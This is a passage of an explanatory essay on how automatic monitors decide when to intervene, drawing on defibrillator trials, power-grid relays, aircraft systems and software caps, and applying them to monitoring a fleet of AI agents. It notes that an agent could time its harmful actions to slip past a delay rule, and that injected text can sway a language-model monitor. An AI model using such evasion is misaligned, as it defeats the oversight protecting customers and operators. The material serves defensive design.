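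The comparison is a form of two-out-of-two voting and has its usual weakness: one failed sensor now disables the function. With two sensors, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which. Boeing and the FAA could accept this because the FAA had concluded that the aircraft is stable with or without MCAS. The same rule would be dangerous on an aircraft that could not fly safely without the system.

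The other two changes would help even if the comparison failed. If a repair shop miscalibrated both sensors in the same way, their false readings would match and MCAS would activate, but it would push the nose down only once, by an amount the pilots could overcome. The pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 recovered from the early activations but eventually lost control as the activations continued.

### Waiting to see whether the danger lasts

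A monitor can also gain evidence from a single sensor by waiting. Many false signals are short, but so are some real dangers. The low frequency that stopped the British trains, for example, lasted about half a minute.

Some of the best evidence about waiting before acting comes from medicine. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a device under the skin that monitors the heart and treats dangerously fast rhythms with either a burst of small electrical pulses, called antitachycardia pacing, or a powerful and painful shock. Therapy is *appropriate* if the rhythm comes from the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, where a very fast rhythm can kill within minutes. It is *inappropriate* if the device reacts to something else, such as a fast rhythm from the upper chambers, which is rarely an emergency. Doctors used to set ICDs to act within a second or two.

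In the MADIT-RIT trial, Moss, Schuger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. All the patients had a high risk of a dangerous rhythm but had not yet had one. The researchers published these results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012:

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
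| Wait at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 seconds | no therapy | 60 seconds |
| Wait at 200–249 beats a minute | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Wait at 250 beats a minute or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Patients with inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Patients with appropriate therapy | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Deaths from any cause | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

Both new settings cut the rate of first inappropriate therapies by more than three-quarters. Appropriate therapies also became much rarer, although patients in all three groups had the same kind of heart disease. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), a summary of the trial, suggests that many of the slower dangerous rhythms stop on their own. The conventional setting had been treating real arrhythmias that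 needed no treatment. In the terms used for the robots and coding agents, p was high for these alarms but L was close to zero.

The deaths are harder to interpret. The risk of death was 55% lower with the high-rate setting than with the conventional one (95% confidence interval, 15% to 76% lower). It was 44% lower with the delayed setting, but the confidence interval for that result just included no difference. The trial was designed mainly to count inappropriate therapies, and 71 deaths across three groups is a small number. The American College of Cardiology treats the results as hypotheses for further study.

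It is also unclear why fewer patients died. Most of the inappropriate therapies that the new settings prevented were pacing, not shocks, so the American College of Cardiology asks whether pacing itself might harm these patients. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, a later review, cites the trial's hazard ratio of 0.21 as a reduction in shocks, but in the trial paper the figure covers any inappropriate therapy.

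Another review, *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, cites contrary evidence. In a pooled analysis of 2,135 patients, arrhythmias treated with a shock from the device were associated with a 20% increase in mortality, while those it treated with pacing were not associated with an increase. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, who were members of the trial team, also write in a later analysis, *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, that the cause of the reduction in mortality has not been fully explained.

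### Later trials of longer delays

Other studies support the finding about unnecessary therapy more firmly than the finding about deaths. The ADVANCE III trial compared a device that acted once 18 of the last 24 heartbeats were too fast with one that waited for 30 of the last 40. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that patients with the longer wait had fewer inappropriate shocks and did not faint more often. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* identifies three randomised trials with such results, and reports that meta-analyses of them found lower mortality and no increase in fainting.

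Non-randomised studies have produced consistent results. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* recounts PREPARE, an earlier study of slower and less aggressive settings, in which 9% of patients received a shock in the first year, compared with 17% under older settings. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices ignored everything below 220 beats a minute. Inappropriate therapy occurred at only 2% a year, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the setting. The registry had no comparison group, so it can show that such a high threshold is tolerable but not that it is better.

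Waiting causes some misses. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* mentions case reports of patients whose rhythm was dangerous but too slow to trigger the device. The undiagnosed rhythm led to heart failure in some of these patients and, in another report, to acute liver failure. Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic accepted such misses in an editorial published with MADIT-RIT. In *AHA*, a news report on the trial, Stuart quotes his advice to make "waiting for certainty of detection" the guiding principle, even though it would mean "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias". Stuart also notes that Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, paid for the trial.

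Better evidence can make a strict threshold less necessary. Single-chamber ICDs sense only the ventricle, while dual-chamber ICDs also sense the upper chambers and can compare the two rhythms. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks in single versus dual chamber*, an analysis of the OPTION trial, estimated the effect of raising the detection threshold from 170 to 200 beats a minute. Significantly fewer patients with single-chamber devices would have had inappropriate shocks, but the change made no difference with dual-chamber devices. The researchers ran this analysis after the trial had ended, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison, but it fits the idea that the second signal had already prevented many of the false alarms that a higher threshold would have.

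Heart rate is also only indirect evidence of a patient's condition. One person may faint at a rate that another barely notices. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes that the device contact the patient through a mobile app before treating, since a patient who is awake and feels well enough to respond may not need a shock yet. This would confirm the state of the system instead of relying on elapsed time, but the proposal is not backed by a trial.

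### Where waiting works

In the defibrillator trials, many of the fast rhythms ended without treatment, needless interventions harmed patients, and patients could usually tolerate the slower rhythms for a minute. A delay before acting is likely to help other monitors too where all three conditions hold. The delayed trip at the refinery steam plant is a similar case.

The delay should also depend on the severity of the danger. Even in the delayed group of MADIT-RIT, the device waited a full minute only when the heart rate was below 200 beats a minute, and it acted after 2.5 seconds at 250 or more. The trial's settings were safe because the delay was shorter at more dangerous heart rates, and a rule with one fixed delay for every alarm would lose that protection.

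When an AI agent's session seems stuck or wasteful, it is usually better to wait before stopping it. An agent that repeats a failed search may recover, and another minute of computing costs little. But if a session is about to send one customer's records to another, the harm is done as soon as the message goes out, so a monitor that waited 60 seconds would act too late even when its alarm was correct. The monitor would have to hold that message while it gathered more evidence, and let the rest of the session continue.

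A capable agent that knew about a 60-second rule could spread out its harmful actions so that no signal lasted that long. A heart doesn't react to being monitored, so the medical trials can't show how well a delay would work against such an agent.

### Adding up evidence over a run

A simple timer restarts from zero if the signal disappears for a moment. The rule in ADVANCE III requires 30 of the last 40 heartbeats to be abnormal, so it can still be met when ten are normal. A more general method gives each observation a weight and acts when the total reaches a threshold. However, a monitor that checks the total after every step has many chances to be wrong. If it applies a test with a 1% false-alarm rate 100 times to independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%.

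*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for deciding when a monitor should intervene that works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets at every step of an agent's run that a warning signal will appear. The odds are fair or worse for the gambler as long as the signal appears no more often than it should in a healthy run. At those odds, the gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of turning $1 into $100, however long the game lasts. The monitor therefore intervenes if the gambler reaches $100, because the run is probably not healthy.

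The gambler's money is the evidence. After each step, the monitor multiplies it by

exp(w × X) / (1 − q + q × exp(w)).

X is 1 if the warning signal appeared at that step and 0 otherwise. The reference level q is the highest average rate at which the signal should appear in a healthy run, and the stake w determines how strongly each step counts. If the signal appears with probability q, the multiplier averages 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. If the probability is lower, the evidence tends to shrink. The monitor acts when the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is an error budget chosen in advance. A budget of 1% gives a threshold of 100.

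Chen and colleagues tested this on a coding agent that used Ministral 3 8B, a small language model, to fix 300 bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. An algorithm learned the warning signal from 180 of the runs by searching combinations of 5,356 simple conditions, such as repeated actions, tool errors and the number of edits. It produced seven rules, and the signal appeared whenever a run met any of them. Even healthy runs often triggered the signal, so the researchers set q at 0.78. The resulting stake was about 0.328.

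With these values, a step with the signal multiplies the evidence by 1.065, and a step without it multiplies the evidence by 0.768. One step without the signal therefore cancels slightly more than four steps with it, and the evidence grows in the long run only if the signal is present in more than about 81% of steps. If the signal is present at every step, the evidence passes 100 at step 73, which is the earliest any run can be stopped.

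### What the betting rule guarantees

The limit of 1 in 100, α, applies only to healthy runs in which the signal's average rate stays at or below q. A designer doesn't know which runs will meet this condition and has to allow for some that don't. If up to 10% of healthy runs can exceed q, as Chen and colleagues allowed in their settings, the limit on false interventions is α plus 10%, or 11%.

Even the 11% assumes that the designer knows the right level in advance. Chen and colleagues had to estimate it from the training runs, so their full guarantee includes another allowance for errors in that estimate. The allowance is large when there are few examples, and only 34 of the 180 training runs were successful. Under the most favourable assumptions, their theorem would give these numbers a limit of about 27% at 95% confidence, before adding the part that comes from the betting itself.

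The theorem also has two conditions. The first is that new successful runs could have come from the same pool as past successful runs, and new failures from the same pool as past failures. A company that changes its agent's model or gives it new kinds of task can no longer assume this. The second is stability, meaning that leaving out or replacing some training runs must not change the monitor's behavior much.

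On the 120 runs reserved for testing, the monitor stopped 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, or 13.6%. With so few successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. The monitor caught 29 of the 98 failing runs. This detection rate was low partly because the researchers had let the learning algorithm disregard up to 60% of the failures to separate the rest more clearly from the successes.

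About 91% of the monitor's stops were justified, but 82% of all runs failed, so stopping runs at random would have been right 82% of the time. The main benefit was that the model read and wrote 34% less text. Among the runs that the monitor allowed to finish, the success rate rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, but the number of solved bugs fell from 22 to 19.

Two of the stopped runs show the limits of adding up evidence. In one, the agent kept trying to replace code it couldn't find, and the run failed. In the other, the agent had made the necessary file permission changes by step 19, and the run would have succeeded. The warning signal was present at every step of both runs, so their evidence was identical until the monitor stopped them at step 73.

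Seventy-three warnings can contain much less information than 73 independent warnings would. One type of condition available to the algorithm counts the errors in the first 20 steps. If a run has enough errors there, the condition stays true until the end, so the same early mistakes count as new evidence at every later step. This doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the theorem does not require the steps to be independent. But more steps of the same signal can't correct this weakness, which voting also has when several sensors share a cause of error.

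Chen and colleagues also point out that their guarantees cover only whether the monitor intervenes, and that the effect of the chosen action depends on the application. A monitor could meet its guarantee on false interventions and still do little good if it rescues few of the failing runs it interrupts.

For the company with 500 agents, a false-stop rate of 1% would be too high even if the rule achieved it exactly. The monitor would make about 100 needless pauses a day and catch at most two harmful sessions, so fewer than 2% of its pauses would be justified. The company could reduce α to 0.1%, but the earliest possible intervention would then move from step 73 to step 92, assuming the reference level and the researchers' formula for the stake stayed the same. An agent that answers a query or issues a refund may need only a dozen steps, so its session would end long before the monitor had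 enough evidence to act.

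## Prohibitions and limits on how much a monitor may stop

A prohibition, unlike a precondition, holds however strong the evidence seems. An *absolute prohibition* applies at all times. The company with 500 agents might forbid its monitor from ever deleting a customer's order history, because no emergency requires deletion and nobody could undo it. Other prohibitions depend on the circumstances, like the railway rule that a passenger alarm may not apply the brakes between stations. A *scope limit* caps how many systems the monitor may act on, how often, or for how long, without a person's approval. The limit on repeated activations of MCAS is one example.

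A very high confidence threshold would not do the same job as a prohibition, because the monitor calculates its own confidence and a broken monitor can report any figure. Halting the company's whole fleet already requires 96% confidence, and the company could raise that to 99.9%. Suppose that a real emergency calls for a fleet-wide halt once in ten years, and that about once in 1,000 days a fault makes the monitor report an emergency with 99.9% confidence when there is none. Over ten years it would report one real emergency and, on average, between three and four false ones, so only about 21% of these reports would be true. Raising the threshold further would not help, because the faulty monitor would pass that too. It also would not stop someone who wanted the agents switched off and could forge the evidence.

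A prohibition that depends on circumstances protects less than an absolute one, because equipment can misread the circumstances. For example, a passenger alarm that may brake a train only at a platform will also brake it in a tunnel if the train's equipment wrongly detects a platform there. An absolute prohibition doesn't depend on any reading, and neither does a cap on how much a monitor may stop, provided a separate system keeps the count.

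### How relays spread the 2003 blackout

A protective relay measures the voltage and current on a power line and disconnects, or trips, the line when it detects a short circuit. The power the line was carrying shifts at once to other lines, so a needless trip adds load to them.

Many relays divide the voltage by the current. A short circuit pulls the voltage down and drives the current up, so the ratio falls, and it falls further if the fault is close. A relay has several zones of protection. Zone 1 covers most of its own line and trips immediately. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the end of the line as a backup for other relays, and it waits one or two seconds so that those relays can act first. To detect such distant faults, zone 3 must respond to a modest fall in the ratio, and very heavy load at low voltage can cause the same fall.

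This happened in Ohio on 14 August 2003. Several lines had already sagged into trees and failed, the local utility's alarm software had stopped working, and the remaining lines were carrying more and more power. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay tripped the Sammis-Star line although there was no fault. According to the official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, thirteen other important lines tripped in the same way in the next five minutes. By 16:13 the cascade was essentially over, and about 50 million people had lost power.

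All these relays had operated according to their settings. The investigators concluded that the relays did not cause the blackout but "greatly expanded and accelerated" its spread. Overloaded lines heat up slowly, and one Ohio line had carried 160% to 180% of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it tripped. The investigators thought that without the relay trips, each line might have lasted as long as 20 or 30 minutes. With even 15 more minutes, the operators might have noticed the problem and cut off some customers to save the rest. Nobody can say how long the lines would have held, because that depends on details such as wind and tree height.

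The problem predated 2003. In 1965 a backup relay tripped one of five lines from an Ontario power station because the load had passed the relay's setting, which the operators didn't know. The other four lines tripped within 2.5 seconds, and the blackout affected 30 million people. In the western United States on 2 July 1996, the grid stayed in balance for 23 seconds after losing two lines and two generators, until a zone 3 relay tripped another line and the grid broke apart. Similar conditions returned the next day, but an operator disconnected some customers by hand and contained the disturbance. These two days fit the Task Force's view that the operators of 2003 could have used more time, although they are not a controlled comparison.

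### A ban on tripping for heavy load

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. FERC's order *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) approved the first version of a rule that keeps relays from tripping on load a line can tolerate.

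Under its main criterion, a relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating for about four hours of use, even if the voltage has dropped to 85% of normal. If V is the line's normal voltage and I its rated current, the relay must therefore ignore any load for which the ratio is at least

0.85 × V / (√3 × 1.5 × I).

For a 345,000-volt line rated at 2,000 amperes, this comes to about 56 ohms. The same line shows about 100 ohms at its full rating and normal voltage, so the relay must tolerate a drop of more than 40%. It can still detect many distant faults, because a short circuit also changes the timing between voltage and current in a way that ordinary load does not. After the blackout, a Michigan utility shortened the reach of some of the relays involved from 88 ohms to 55.

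The rule limits where an owner may set a relay's threshold, which in effect prohibits the relay from tripping within the protected range. The relay must not trip for a 40% overload, even one that lasts all day, and a person has to decide what to do about it. This weakens backup protection, since a relay with a shorter reach may miss a distant fault that other relays have failed to clear.

It is hard to tell how many blackouts the rule has prevented, because large blackouts are rare and the relay standard arrived along with stricter rules on tree trimming, operator training and enforcement. The problem persisted in some places. In September 2011 a blackout in southern California, Arizona and Mexico affected about 2.7 million customers. FERC and NERC found that some owners had set transformer relays to trip just above the emergency rating, which left operators too little time to reduce the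 load. At the time, the relay standard applied automatically only at 200,000 volts and above, and the first transformers to trip fed a 92,000-volt network.

### No-trip zones

Power stations also have monitors, which disconnect them if the grid's voltage or frequency strays too far from normal. When a station disconnects during a shortage, the frequency falls further, closer to the limits at which other stations disconnect. Standards therefore define a *no-trip zone*, a range of conditions and durations in which a station must stay connected.

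FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025) approved two such standards. PRC-024-4 restricts the protection settings of conventional generators. PRC-029-1 covers solar farms, batteries and most modern wind farms, which feed the grid through electronic converters called inverters. It goes beyond settings and requires the plant to stay connected and keep operating, which engineers call *ride-through*. FERC had earlier listed twelve NERC reports on how inverters, which react within milliseconds, behaved during disturbances. Some inverters had cut their output or disconnected when the grid needed them.

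NERC took the terminology for its zones from a voluntary engineering standard, IEEE 2800, and rejected stricter limits after objections from industry. On a 60 Hz grid, the IEEE standard requires a plant to stay connected indefinitely between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for about five minutes between 57.0 and 58.8 Hz. PRC-029-1 also requires a plant to ride through up to four voltage deviations within ten seconds, and allows it to trip if there are more.

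These prohibitions have exceptions. A plant may disconnect under four specified conditions to protect its hardware. Older plants whose equipment cannot comply can obtain an exemption that lasts until the owner replaces it. FERC has told NERC to assess how much the exemptions reduce reliability.

Both standards took effect on 1 October 2026. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce them, warned in its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026) that there were too few qualified manufacturers and vendors for every plant to be ready, and said that enforcement staff could use discretion. A revised version, PRC-029-2, had already passed an industry ballot in July with 88% approval, according to NYSRC's *NERC Standards Balloting Summary RRS 312* (2026).

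Two wildfires in California offer some evidence that a delay can prevent needless trips, though they did not test a prohibition. In August 2016, short circuits near the Blue Cut fire led solar plants to cut about 1,200 megawatts (MW) of output. NERC attributed about 700 MW of this to inverters that misread a briefly distorted signal as a frequency below 57 Hz. The real frequency had barely changed, but a no-trip zone could not have prevented these trips because the false reading was outside it. Manufacturers then added a delay before frequency trips. When another fire caused a similar disturbance in October 2017, NERC found no trips from false frequency readings. Solar output still fell by about 900 MW, mostly because of how the inverters responded to voltage.

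NERC's report on the second fire also described a misunderstanding of the rule. The standard required plants to stay connected while voltage was inside the no-trip zone and allowed them, but did not require them, to disconnect outside it. Many owners had set their inverters to trip as soon as voltage left the zone. A designer who forbids a monitor to act under certain conditions should make clear whether it must act under all other conditions or is only allowed to.

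A no-trip zone protects the grid only if the equipment complies with it. On 28 April 2025, voltage rose across Spain's grid and plants disconnected one after another, which helped push the voltage higher still. Almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Spain's government concluded that some plants had disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed them to.

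### Data centres that disconnect together

Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the loss of equally large customers. On 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a transmission line in the eastern United States. Automatic controls tried several times to restore the line, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. The utility's relays cleared each one within 66 milliseconds. NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances* reports that nearby data centres switched about 1,500 MW of demand to their own backup supplies in the same period. The drop in demand raised the voltage to 7% above nominal, and operators had to bring it down.

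NERC traced much of the loss to a rule used in some data centres, under which the backup equipment disconnects from the grid after three voltage disturbances within a minute and stays off until someone reconnects it by hand. The rule is a reasonable way to protect one building, but if many buildings in the same area use it, they all disconnect together.

A larger event followed in 2026, when data centres in Virginia dropped more than 3,000 MW of demand within seconds. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, treats the 2024 disturbance as a precedent and expects mandatory ride-through rules soon. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, argues that data centre policy must cover how the centres behave during operation as well as who pays for their power.

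NERC had issued its highest level of alert that May. Its models could not predict how 77% of the roughly 33,000 MW of data-centre load it reviewed would respond to a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, replied that any rules should reflect what the equipment can do and not single out one kind of customer. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM, the grid operator for the region that includes Virginia, sent separate proposals to FERC in November.

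The break-even formula helps explain why someone other than the owner has to set such rules. A data centre that disconnects avoids L, the possible damage to its own servers and business, but most of C, the strain on the grid, falls on others. An owner who counts only its own losses will set a threshold that is too low for everyone else, even with a more accurate sensor.

### Do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions

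Rules can conflict, so designers need to decide in advance which one takes priority. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on F-16 fighters since 2014, has three requirements in a fixed order: first do no harm, then do not impede, and last avoid collisions, which is the system's purpose.

Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to hit the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot over Arizona who had lost consciousness in a hard turn. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

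Under the first requirement, the system must not create a new danger, for instance by pulling up because of a faulty position reading. If its sensors are unreliable, it should do nothing, although the pilot then loses its protection. The second requirement matters because fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose. Auto GCAS therefore waits until roughly the last second and a half in which a recovery is still possible, and the pilot can override it. If avoiding collisions came first, engineers would start the pull-up earlier for a larger safety margin. This would interrupt many manoeuvres, and pilots might then switch the system off.

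Engineers can't apply the order strictly, because every sudden pull-up carries some risk, and a system forbidden to risk any harm would never act. In practice, they turn the first two requirements into testable limits, then prevent as many collisions as they can within them.

This ranking also depends on having a competent pilot who is nearly always in control, so that most interventions would be mistakes. Nuclear reactor designers put preventing accidents ahead of avoiding interruptions, because a reactor is safe when shut down and a missed accident could be enormous. The company's agents are closer to the aircraft, since nearly all their sessions are harmless. If the company adopted the aircraft's ranking, its monitor would first have to avoid leaving an order half changed, then avoid disturbing ordinary sessions, and only within those limits try to stop as many harmful sessions as possible.

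### Caps on servers and machines

Software engineers often use scope limits where a mistaken intervention could spread. Envoy is an open-source program that distributes requests among a group of servers. By default, it can eject a server that returns five errors in a row. It then sends that server no requests for 30 seconds, or for longer if the errors recur. It will not normally eject more than 10% of the group. If it had already ejected ten servers from a group of 100, an eleventh that returned errors would stay in use.

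As on the power grid, the cap exists because each ejected server leaves more work for the rest. If most of the servers seem to be failing, the failures probably share a cause, such as a broken database, and ejecting the servers would not fix it. By default, Envoy also ignores its health checks and spreads requests over all the servers when the checks show that fewer than half are healthy.

Kubernetes, which runs programs across large groups of machines, limits how fast it intervenes. When a machine stops responding for about five minutes, Kubernetes evicts the programs on it and starts replacements elsewhere. By default it does this for at most one machine every ten seconds in each zone, a set of machines that might share a building or a power supply. If at least 55% of the machines in a zone look unhealthy, the rate drops to one every 100 seconds, or to zero in a group of 50 machines or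 fewer. Emptying 600 machines would take 100 minutes at the normal rate but almost 17 hours at the reduced one, so engineers have time to step in.

If every machine in every zone appears unhealthy, Kubernetes stops evicting pods, because the most likely explanation is that its own controller has lost its network connection. This reasoning is less reliable for AI agents. Five hundred separate machines rarely break at once, but one hidden instruction could make 500 agents go wrong together if they use the same model and read the same documents.

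### The CrowdStrike outage

Caps on a monitor's decisions do not cover every way it can stop other systems. CrowdStrike's Falcon is security software that watches computers for signs of attack and can block malicious programs. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers running Falcon. The file referred to 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read memory it should not have used. Because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

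CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate, and many of them would not restart until someone removed the file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations.

Falcon had not flagged any of these computers as being in danger, so a cap on its decisions would not have applied. Every computer that processed the file failed for the same reason, which in the terms used for voting sensors is an entirely shared error. CrowdStrike's checking tool had missed the mismatch, and the company had sent the file to all its customers at once. Limiting how many computers received the update at first would have contained the damage, and CrowdStrike has since begun to release such files in stages. The company with 500 agents would likewise need to try each change to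 its monitor on a few agents before applying it to all of them.

### Twenty-five agents an hour

Under the company's new scope limit, its monitor may stop up to 25 agents in any hour, and a person must approve any stops beyond that.

The monitor raises about 52 alarms a day, or roughly two an hour. Even if it stopped an agent after every alarm, it would almost never reach the limit of 25 stops in an hour by chance. Reaching the limit is therefore a sign that either the monitor is broken or something has affected many agents at once.

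Suppose a bad update makes the monitor flag all 500 agents. With the hourly cap, it stops 25 of them and delays about 21 sessions in the first hour, compared with about 417 if it halted the fleet. But if nobody responds, it can stop another 25 every hour, and the whole fleet will be down within a day. An hourly cap therefore needs a second cap on how many agents can be stopped at one time, like Envoy's 10% cap.

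The cap does harm when a mass alarm is real. At the prices given earlier, halting the fleet needlessly costs $1,000 per agent. If a compromised agent does harm in every session, leaving it running for ten minutes costs about $2,800 on average. Waiting ten minutes for a person is then worthwhile only if fewer than 26% of mass alarms are real. If the person takes an hour to answer, the cost of waiting rises to about $16,700 per agent and the break-even share falls to 6%. A cap that makes sense during office hours can therefore be dangerous at night if people take longer to answer then.

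The company can reduce this drawback by applying the cap only to stopping agents, so the monitor can still block single refunds from the remaining agents while it waits. The company should also keep the count outside the monitor. If the system that issues the agents' credentials rejects the 26th revocation request, the cap will hold even when the monitor's own count is wrong.

### Instructions and outside enforcement

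If the monitor is a language model, the company could write the limit into its instructions, and the model would probably follow it most of the time. But other text also influences the model's output, and an attacker may have written some of it. A rule enforced by separate software doesn't depend on how the model interprets text. For example, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has denials that no permission can override.

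*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 works on agents that manage networks and computer systems. It makes a similar distinction between listing an agent's duties in a document and enforcing them. For enforcement, it calls for gates that the agent cannot bypass, such as policy checks and approvals. The review also found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose problems, but much less complete evidence for agents that change a system.

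Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built a security agent in which a language model reads alerts about possible attacks and recommends a response but cannot write commands. The model must supply a target and choose from six types of action: block an internet address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account, or run a script prepared in advance. Ordinary software then checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format, fills in a prepared command, and checks the result again. Settings also limit how many actions the system can take in one cycle and how soon it can repeat an action on the same target.

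The researchers simulated three kinds of attack, which produced 54 alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions. In the first scenario, all 36 proposals named the right action and target. In the second, the model correctly proposed to stop a process but took the target from the wrong part of the alert. The software would have rejected the command because the target was in the wrong format. In the third, the researchers expected the model to disable a user account, but it proposed four times to block an internet address.

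The list had no effect on those last four proposals, because blocking an address is a permitted action. Koutidis and colleagues count this as a success because the model stayed within a safe set of actions. But those actions are not always safe. Blocking the wrong address could cut off a customer, and the list also includes deleting files. Similarly, the format check would accept a valid process number that belonged to the wrong process. The confinement reliably prevents commands that its designers never approved, but it can't ensure that the model picks the right command from the list.

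All 41 proposals waited for manual approval, and the researchers carried out none of them. The test therefore shows which proposals the checks would have let through, but not what the system would do if it acted alone. It also did not stress-test the limits on repeated and simultaneous actions, which matter most for preventing overreaction.

A separate part of the study shows why it is risky to rely on the model's own judgement. The researchers gave the model 200 hostile inputs mixed with ordinary records, and it recognised only 25% of them. Adding a filter raised this to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one harmless record in 1,000. But the filter also uses a language model, and 11 hostile inputs still got past it. It also increased the typical processing time from 0.3 seconds to 14 seconds, so the researchers consider it unsuitable for immediate decisions. The study did not compare giving the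 model a prohibition as an instruction with enforcing the same prohibition through an outside check. Still, if one hostile input in 18 can reach the model, the limits on the model's actions should not depend on its ability to recognise hostile inputs.

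## Choosing the mildest sufficient response and restarting afterwards

When a monitor's rules allow several interventions, it should use the mildest one that will prevent the harm. Blocking a refund, for example, is too mild if the agent has other ways to send the money. Designers often rank the options by severity, from writing a note in a log to halting every system.

### Eight responses for 500 agents

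The company with 500 agents adds four responses to the monitor's original list. This table uses typical speeds and the costs assumed earlier.

| Response | Speed | How to reverse it | Harm if the alarm is false | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Immediate | Nothing to reverse | A reviewer's time | Everything, including the harm |
| Warn the agent | Seconds | Hard once the agent has changed course | The agent may drop a correct answer | Everything, if the agent ignores the warning |
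| Block one action | Under a second to several seconds | Allow the action | One customer waits for a refund | The session, and other routes to the same result |
| Offer a safe alternative | Seconds | Allow the original action | The agent may do something less useful | The session, and other routes to the same result |
| Pause the session | Seconds | Resume from the saved point | One customer waits, at a cost of $1,000 | Payments already sent, and the agent's other sessions |
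| Revoke the agent's access | Seconds to minutes, if old keys take time to expire | Issue new credentials | All of that agent's customers wait, and changes may stop halfway | The model, and any keys the company forgot to revoke |
| Halt one agent | Seconds | Restart it, without its unsaved work | About 20 sessions for each day it is off | Scheduled tasks and programs it started elsewhere |
| Halt all 500 agents | Seconds to minutes | Restart in stages | About 417 sessions an hour, at a cost of $500,000 | Scheduled tasks, and transfers already at the bank |

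The monitor doesn't have to try each milder response first. It can go straight to a block when the harm would be immediate, as with a leak of customer records.

A milder response can be worthwhile even if it often fails. Suppose a needless block costs the company $50, and a justified one saves $10,000 on average instead of $20,000, because half the time the agent does the same harm by another route. Blocking is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 50 / 10,050 chance of being real, or about 0.5%. With 3.5% of alarms real, blocking on every alarm would gain about $15,500 a day, while pausing on every alarm would lose about $14,000.

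After the second check confirms an alarm, pausing is better than blocking because it gains about $30,000 a day, compared with $16,000. The company could therefore hold the suspicious action at the first alarm and pause the session only if the second check confirms the alarm.

### What an agent does after a block

This arithmetic depends on whether an agent can still finish its task after a block. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents under attack through conversation, compares two guards. Tool-Guard blocked 7.1% of the actions that would have changed something, and the agent still reached the correct, safe result in 91.7% of the episodes with a block. A stricter guard with a checklist blocked 32.2% of such actions. In 101 harmless episodes, it never approved an action that the agent was authorised to take, and 100 of those episodes failed.

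Recovery after a block seems to depend on whether the block was justified. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a guard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those runs the agent then completed the authorised version. The guard also blocked nine authorised actions, and none of those runs achieved the intended result. The numbers are small, but a plausible explanation is that an agent stopped from doing something forbidden can still use the permitted route, while a mistaken block closes that route.

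Holding an action for a decision can preserve work that an outright refusal would lose. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that runs an agent inside a small virtual machine and holds its file changes and network traffic at the boundary. If the written policy can't settle a case, another language model decides, though a person could do so instead. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the system cut the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and agents completed 85.1% of harmless tasks. With a strict version that refused everything the policy could not approve, agents completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks, and the system was not measurably safer.

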